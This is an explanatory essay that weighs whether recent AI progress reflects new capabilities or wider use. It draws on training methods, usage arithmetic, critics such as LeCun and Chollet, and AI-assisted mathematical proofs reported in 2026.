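# Are recent gains in AI real advances or wider use of existing technology?

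## What the question asks

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. They became widely known in late November 2022, when the American developer OpenAI released a free chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. Three years later, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report also lists tasks that these systems can now do but could not do reliably when ChatGPT appeared: pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from a simple request, and answer doctoral-level science questions.

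AI is both more widely used and more capable than it was, and people disagree about how much of the apparent leap comes from each change. Some see a real advance in what machines can do, while others see an existing technology reaching more users. "Existing technology" can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how developers build a language model and what happens when someone uses one.

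### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. To train it, developers show it examples, measure its error and adjust the weights to reduce it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's leading models use. Earlier networks for text mostly processed a sentence one position at a time. A transformer compares every position with every other, calculates how relevant each is to the others, and combines their information in proportion to that relevance. Because chips that perform thousands of calculations at once can run these comparisons in parallel, the design made it practical to train much larger models.

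The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Such a model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

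In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this mismatch with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced new responses, the second network scored them, and the researchers adjusted GPT-3's weights to favour responses that scored well. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts receive scores and the better ones become more likely. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original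 GPT-3 with 175 billion. The same procedure produced ChatGPT later that year.

In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's answers, so a developer doesn't need a human judge. OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024 and credited large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not publish its method. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a method four months later. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question and earns a point for each correct one. The training rule subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this arithmetic leaves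 out.) If all 16 are wrong, they score the same, and the question provides no signal about correctness. During training, success on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, with hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before the answer.

All that working takes computing power when the model is used, called inference compute, which is separate from the computing power used in training. More inference compute improves results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the same exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, 83% when the researchers took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when they used a scoring function to choose among 1,000.

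A model by itself only produces text. A harness, which Bengio and colleagues call "scaffolding", is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a harness, for example by browsing the web or running code. In 2025 agents advanced from programming jobs that take a person under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. Progress in 2026 was fast but had become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Full autonomy was still uncommon in the autumn of 2026, even inside a leading developer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR learned at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the company's research advanced mainly with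 AI as an assistant.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who describes recent AI as existing technology may mean that its methods are old, that its abilities are old, or that only the number of users is new. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

The transformer was a new method that improved a familiar service, machine translation. Computers had translated between languages for decades when Vaswani and colleagues tested their design on English and German. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, and it needed less than a third of that system's training computation.

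GPT-3 is the reverse case, and shows that old methods can produce new abilities. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as that of its predecessor, GPT-2, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples typed into the prompt, with no change to its weights. It could use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, or do three-digit arithmetic. On one set of trivia questions, it matched the best specially trained systems that, like GPT-3, could not consult documents. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability to learn from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2, which was over 100 times smaller. Participants in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable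 that scale alone had produced it.

ChatGPT's launch comes closest to a case of wider use without a technical advance. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, and that the underlying model had finished training early in 2022. In November, the public got free access through a web page with a chat box. But the technology had also changed somewhat. AIwire (2022) pointed out that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was an update OpenAI had not previously announced. OpenAI's post also includes an example in which ChatGPT corrects a question's false premise that Columbus arrived in America in 2015, which InstructGPT had treated as true.

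A new ability can also exist before the public has access to it. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. In this dispute, capability means what a system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it well, however few people use it. Deployment means putting the system into a product, and diffusion means its spread through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it.

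The words "prompts it well" matter in that definition because a product can improve a great deal for its users without any change in capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it when simply asked, whereas GPT-3 needed more careful prompting to do the same. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and some of what looked like progress in 2022 was probably elicitation.

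People who argue about this often confuse claims about methods with claims about abilities. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that benchmark curves (scores over time on fixed sets of tasks) can settle it. This is a good question about methods, but it presents a false choice about abilities, because with GPT-3 a larger budget changed what the model could do.

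### Users, attempts and success

A little arithmetic shows how growth in use and growth in ability combine:

tasks completed = users × attempts per user × success rate

Take an invented example, an AI service at two dates.

| | Users | Attempts per user per week | Success rate | Tasks completed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 million | 10 | 30% | 3 million |
| Later | 5 million | 20 | 60% | 60 million |
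| Growth | ×5 | ×2 | ×2 | ×20 |

The twentyfold rise is 5 (users) times 2 (intensity of use) times 2 (ability). Wider use had the larger effect on its own. With success stuck at 30%, the extra users and attempts would still have raised the total from 3 million tasks to 30 million, while better success alone would have raised it to only 6 million. Of the full gain of 57 million tasks, wider use alone therefore accounts for 27 million and ability alone for 3 million. The other 27 million exist only because both changed, and there is no arithmetical rule for assigning them to one or the other.

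The factors also affect one another. A service that works more often attracts more people, so some of the growth in users comes from improved ability. If new users bring easier requests than the early enthusiasts did, the success rate can rise without any change to the system. It can also stay flat while the system improves, because experienced users may hand over harder jobs.

The arithmetic fails entirely for tasks at which the success rate used to be zero. Five million users making twenty attempts each would have had no successes, and neither would five billion. If the rate later rises to 60%, the last row of the table has no multiple, because calculating it would require dividing by zero, and none of the new output can be attributed to wider use alone.

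An average can hide this. Suppose half the requests in the invented example were to draft letters and half were to repair faulty software. At the earlier date, the service succeeded with 60% of the letters and none of the repairs, which averages to 30%. At the later date, it succeeds with 60% of both. The figures in the table above stay the same. Successful letters rise from 3 million a week to 30 million, entirely through wider use. Successful repairs rise from none to 30 million a week, none of which would have been possible without the new ability.

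Real scores have the same ambiguity. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, its model without o1's reasoning training, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems on the AIME, while o1 solved 11.1. GPT-4o's average could come from a 12% chance on every problem, in which case o1 does reliably what GPT-4o did occasionally. It could also come from a 90% chance on two problems and no chance on the other thirteen, in which case o1 solves problems that GPT-4o could not.

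It is also hard to tell a success rate of zero from a very low one. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would look useless in most tests, but the invented service's 100 million weekly attempts would produce 100,000 successes, though someone would have to pick them out from the failures. Some systems that seemed to lack an ability may therefore have had it, but hardly anyone had tried often enough to see it.

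Wider use may not help with other tasks. METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the true success rate is zero, more users will not produce a useful design. User counts cannot settle the part of the dispute about how many tasks had a true success rate of zero in 2022 and have one well above zero now.

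There are three competing answers to this question. The first is that developers scaled up and packaged known techniques, and the main change is that far more people now use them. The second is that the systems themselves have changed, and the best can complete kinds of tasks that every earlier machine failed at. The third is that AI's abilities are growing quickly but its use is growing slowly, because people and institutions need years to reorganize their work around a new tool.

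## The view that mostly the reach has changed

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Yann LeCun told an online audience that the chatbot was nothing revolutionary. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," he said, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. He said it was just "well put together". Popular Science reported that he also said Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar language models.

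LeCun then explained on Twitter that he wanted to correct a public belief that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough "far ahead of everyone else", and that he had no quarrel with OpenAI. Carpenter (2023) wrote in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* that AI researchers generally agreed with him. LeCun's claim was about methods and OpenAI's lead over its rivals. Others have since made similar arguments about AI as a whole, but ChatGPT remains the best example for the view that the public mostly saw a large increase in access.

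### From GPT-3 to the chat window

OpenAI reached ChatGPT in three steps over about two and a half years. The first was GPT-3, which in 2020 could already pick up a task from a few examples if its users knew how to ask. Someone who wanted a sentence translated got the best results by typing several sentences with their translations, then adding the new sentence and leaving a gap for the model to fill.

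The second step was the training on human feedback that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of an untuned one about 135 times larger, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the reach view. The small model almost certainly knew less, but it did what people asked. For an ordinary user, a modest amount of extra training helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. However, the contractors were judging which answers they liked, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks either model could complete with the best possible prompt.

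The free chat window was the third step. Until then OpenAI had offered its language models mainly to software developers, for a fee. The chat window required no payment or programming, and it made prompting easier. Each time a user sends a message, the software also passes the model the conversation so far. The user can therefore write "shorter" or "that's wrong" after a poor answer and doesn't have to compose a perfect request in advance.

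The timing of ChatGPT's success supports the view that mostly the reach has changed. The InstructGPT method and ChatGPT's underlying model both existed months before the chatbot was released in November 2022, but the public took little notice until then. Within two months of the release, millions of people were using it. The technology had not changed enough in the months before the release to explain that growth.

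LeCun also gave reasons why Google and Meta hadn't launched a product like ChatGPT first. He said their systems had "major flaws" and established companies had more to lose than "cash-hungry startups". Both companies were already using transformers "absolutely everywhere", including in translation, content moderation and recommendations, and Meta had been running large language models for more than three billion people for years. So the technology already reached billions of people before ChatGPT, but few of them knew about it or could tell it what to do until direct use spread in late 2022.

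Free access alone was not enough, though. Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in the summer of 2022, and in mid-November, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, it released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific writing. According to Carpenter, BlenderBot 3's replies were sometimes incoherent, sometimes offensive and sometimes conspiratorial, and Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration after three days of criticism. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded partly because it had reached "a certain threshold of reliability", which depends on ability as well as packaging.

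LeCun disagreed, saying that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT and was withdrawn because of a hostile reaction on Twitter. The Decoder gives no measurements that would settle the disagreement. LeCun added that if ChatGPT had since become the better system, this was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying cheap labour to label it. On his account, wider use would have helped improve ChatGPT itself, which makes the events of that winter harder to explain by reach alone.

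### Old ideas and new data

David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made the argument about the whole field in September 2025. In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, he traces today's systems back to Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematical logic of neural networks in the 1940s, machine learning in the 1950s, and the shift from hand-written rules to statistics in the 1990s. He argues that useful systems came so much later because they needed internet-scale training data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. He uses this history to argue against stringent new regulation. If AI is one more stage in the evolution of computing, he reasons, governments can manage its risks by adapting their rules, as they did for earlier technologies.

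Moschella's chronology skips from the 1990s to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. It omits the transformer, the most obvious candidate for an important recent invention. Even a complete chronology would only trace the history of the ideas, and Moschella doesn't claim that the abilities are equally old. He calls current systems "amazing and highly useful" and says they emerged only recently. He also counts the internet and social media as products of evolution, and he thinks the move to a mobile, social internet changed most consumers' lives far more than AI has. So a technology he calls evolutionary can still do many things that weren't possible before.

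The AI researcher Jack Morris offers a more technical version, which does include the transformer. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, a reprint of an essay he wrote around April 2025, he counts four breakthroughs behind today's language models. He argues that each mattered because it let developers train models on a kind of data that nobody had used at scale.

| Breakthrough | Year | New source of data |
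|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures |
| Transformers | 2017 | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of good and bad text |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Software that checks answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris considers the learning methods old. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6, so training pushes the model to give the right token a high probability. Morris traces this measure to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning in the last two rows to methods from 1992.

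He suspects that even the transformer was replaceable. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent a year or so building a counterpart to BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on a different design. Trained on the same data, it performed about as well as the original. This suggests that another design might have learned much of what transformers learned from the web, though one result with a model that is small by today's standards can't show that design never matters.

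The last row of the table is harder to explain by data alone. Calculators and compilers had existed for decades, but they were of little use as a source of training data until language models had learned enough from web text to sometimes get a hard problem right. Under a method like DeepSeek's, a model that always failed at competition mathematics would have learned almost nothing from a program that checked its answers.

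Morris accepts that AI systems get a little smarter every year, but he was sceptical about how much. He pointed out that language models had scored only 5% on a recent mathematical olympiad. But about three months later, an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level.

### Automation and the physical world

Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to saying that the abilities are nothing new. In Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025), he revives an argument he first made in 2016, that what people call AI is automation, and that automation is not a mind. He explains how automation works in a sequel, Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*. Engineers first represent a problem in a form that a computer can handle, such as a chessboard as a tree of possible moves. Then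 they specify a finite series of steps to run on it. Both choices exclude almost everything else, which is why Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, couldn't play checkers.

Larson thinks language models have the same limitation. Their representation is text divided into tokens, and their specification is the transformer's prediction loop. He calls them "Wide AI" because they can converse on many subjects. He grants that they are a real innovation, but considers their breadth "a trick of scale" that leads no closer to general intelligence. He took the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that scaling had reached its limits. In another piece, *5 More Mistakes About AI*, he argues that AI is now mainly about resources and only secondarily about ideas.

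The comparison with Deep Blue is misleading, because its engineers specified how to search for good chess moves. OpenAI's researchers specified how to predict text, and GPT-3 learned in training to add three-digit numbers and use an invented word in a sentence without anyone specifying how. Larson's limit is also very loose. It allows anything that people can write down as tokens, including legal advice, software and mathematical proofs, so a language model could become much more capable and still stay within it.

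LeCun's current position is easier to test, because he says more precisely where language models fail. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Meta's chief executive in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. Oreskovic (2026) reports that the startup raised $1.03 billion on a bet that large language models are the wrong tool for building truly intelligent machines. LeCun worked for a competitor of OpenAI in 2023, and he now has a direct financial interest in the failure of OpenAI's approach.

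"We have systems that can manipulate language, and they fool us," Yann LeCun said in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, but they are "completely helpless" in the physical world. Brown's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also describes his alternative, a "world model" that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. This lets it compare several plans before it acts. LeCun believes that language models can't do this, and that nobody should trust them to act on their own as agents.

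He supports his case with a calculation about children, which Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, sets out. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 115 trillion bytes

That is roughly the amount of text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. The calculation is a reminder of how much people learn without words. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child learns from them, as LeCun's own research suggests. He told Gamble that he spent years failing to build systems that predicted video pixel by pixel, because much of the detail is unpredictable, and that a good system should discard the unpredictable detail.

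LeCun makes two large exceptions to his pessimism about language models, coding and mathematics, where he says they work well because manipulating symbols is itself the basis of reasoning. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said in Paris in July 2026 that they could pass the bar exam and write code but were "completely useless" with video or data from industrial sensors. He agrees that today's models are useful and denies only that they will lead to human-level intelligence. He may be right about that, but a prediction about the technology's limits is not evidence about how much it has already advanced.

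### Whether old techniques mean old abilities

Moschella and Morris, and LeCun in 2023, make the weaker claim that the methods are old. Larson, and LeCun in more recent remarks, make a stronger claim about abilities, but it is about a limit they think language models will not pass. None of the four argues that machines could already do in 2022 everything they can do today. Someone who believes that only the reach has changed would have to show that they could. The age of the techniques doesn't show this, because old techniques can produce new abilities, as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

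LeCun's remarks about ChatGPT also don't apply well to its successors. The established methods in 2023 were transformers and human feedback, to which developers in 2024 added large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Even if Morris is right that this too derives from work done in 1992, it produced o1, which far outscored GPT-4o in high-school competition mathematics.

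A far harder case followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that nobody had yet checked the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by 25 November it had been verified by the communities around Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

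Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the news of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) also stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that any current AI could have done it alone. An expert can get more out of a model than most users can, so some of the credit belongs to skilled use. Growth in the number of users explains very little of the result, because the proof came from one mathematician working with one company's model. He is also unlikely to have managed it with the ChatGPT of 2022, given how badly GPT-4o did on a high-school exam two years later.

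Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, took the proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post, which did not dispute the proof; mathematics was already one of his two exceptions.

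## The view that the systems themselves have changed

LeCun and Musk disagreed about whether the Riemann proof was a sign of superintelligence. A more modest argument is that if the best AI system now completes a task that no earlier system completed for anyone, wider distribution can't be the reason.

One good case is enough for this argument, but good cases are hard to find. The result must be correct, the system must have done a substantial share of the work, and there must be some reason to think that earlier systems couldn't have done it. The last condition is hard to establish because hardly anyone spends much money running an obsolete model on a famous problem.

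### A critic's own test

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, had argued for years that language models mostly recall patterns from their training and adapt poorly to anything new. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, that tests for this weakness. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

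On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7% on puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough and said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result.

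His change of mind matters because he had chosen the test himself five years earlier, and the result went against his position. But he still didn't consider o3 a general intelligence, and he pointed out that it failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on public practice puzzles from the same test, so some of the gain may have come from that practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a harder set of puzzles appeared in 2025, the best AI systems scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. So o3 could do something new for a machine in 2024, but its limits soon became clear on the next test.

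### From exam questions to open problems

Many claims that AI has overtaken human experts come from the companies that built the systems. Margondai and colleagues discount these claims and give more weight to results that outsiders have certified, such as Google DeepMind's at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, the silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later its Gemini Deep Think model earned 35 points, a certified gold. It worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and finished within the contestants' time limit. The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

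A medical comparison from the same period is weaker evidence. An AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The cases were also unusually hard, and the study came from the system's developer.

Open problems test new ability better than Olympiad problems, whose solutions the organisers already know, because nobody can have taught the model the answer. In late 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry with no human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Peer review was still pending then. The first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about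 how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced that result in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

In July, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem a colleague had suggested to him. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof.

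These dates are hard to reconcile with the view that AI has mainly become more widely used. Hundreds of millions of people were already using leading AI systems by late 2025, and many mathematicians must have been among them. If mathematicians had lacked only access, they should have started solving famous problems with AI in 2023 or 2024. They did need time to learn what to ask, but more than three years with no such result, followed by a rush of them within six months, fits a change in the models much better than a change in the number of users.

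### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down in a finite time. In OpenAI's version, an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving Navier–Stokes, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, which cites the Guardian, the effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems.

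With that many attempts, even a system that nearly always fails can succeed. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a one-in-10,000 chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Agents that share their work are not independent, so this isn't a model of what OpenAI did. It does show why one success after such a large effort is weak evidence of what the system can do on an ordinary attempt. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't address the argument about distribution, because OpenAI paid for more attempts by a model that the public couldn't use rather than giving more people access to an existing model.

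A more serious complication is how much the result owes to human ideas. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how to make a fluid break down by applying a force to it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were using AI to help them build on that work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, and that Buckmaster said its agents followed the same route he and Alpöge had taken. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. In November, many people considered the result credible, but it had no formal recognition. It is reasonable evidence that AI agents can finish a very hard proof, but it does little to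 show that they can find the approach on their own.

### Choosing the winners

OpenAI released several hundred more results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Either total is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. A company can also publicise the famous problems that suit its system and not mention the rest.

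Selection of this kind can make a system look more versatile than it is, but it can't produce a correct proof from a system that is unable to write one. If no earlier system could have solved any of the published problems, the ability is new, even if it is narrow.

The most important result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and it extends in a standard way to complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the primes are spread. If no zero has a real part greater than θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^θ. The Riemann hypothesis implies that θ is 1/2. If it is true, the estimate for the primes below 10^20, of which there are about 2.2 × 10^18, is off by at most roughly 10^10. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis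 makes the weaker claim that θ is some number below 1.

Outside experts have worked through OpenAI's proof of the weaker claim. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker claim. The proof draws partly on techniques that he and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology pioneered. It connects existing concepts in a way mathematicians hadn't noticed, though they had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Many good human proofs could be described the same way, and the result is new even though the ideas behind it are familiar.

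### The Riemann hypothesis

The full hypothesis is the best answer to the complaint about selected successes, because people had singled it out long before any AI could attempt it. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, said it was the mathematical result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Few people expected it so soon. Professional-grade forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI.

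In August 2026 Anthropic published work by an unreleased version of Claude that had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis. The model found a related result instead, and two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the related result significant, but said that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

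Alpöge announced one on 20 November, a day after Anthropic went public. The company had an obvious interest in good news, so independent checks matter more than usual. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code.

A Lean proof can still mislead people if the code proves a different theorem from the famous one, relies on an extra assumption, or exploits a fault in the checking software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day, addresses all three risks. Volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and two independent tools found them identical. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written in different programming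 languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not affect them. There is also a formal proof, relative to set theory, that two of the checkers can't accept a false proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all the broader families that interest mathematicians.

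The proof is therefore almost certainly correct. Formal recognition will take years, because the Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", but at the start of December the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

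People are slowly coming to understand the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow, and another of 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version the next day. Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers with help from several AI models. A draft from 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

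### The jockey and the horse

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks on their claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He began from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about a simpler number system, which uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, by his own account, Alpöge replaced the technique with a series of transformations and Claude calculated how many were needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

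Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the partnership between Alpöge and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes at length. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. That criticism may be fair, but Alpöge's lack of understanding is useful evidence here. He can't have dictated steps he can't explain, so the model must have supplied a large part of the argument.

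Expert steering does complicate the comparison with August. The earlier attempt used a different approach and an earlier version of Claude, and in the autumn Alpöge contributed the opening idea. Nobody has reported giving the August model the same idea and the same six weeks. Some of the improvement between summer and autumn may therefore have come from better direction, though this is a much weaker explanation for the gain since 2022. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* noted that it was also unclear, when Alpöge announced the proof, how much computing power it had needed.

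Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have been close to proving the hypothesis without AI. On the same day, he released an incomplete manuscript of more than 900 pages, after almost 12 years of work. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considered it credible and free of major gaps, and said its approach was completely different from Alpöge's. If Masullo is right, AI wasn't necessary for solving the problem, but Claude's part in the other proof would still be something no machine had done before.

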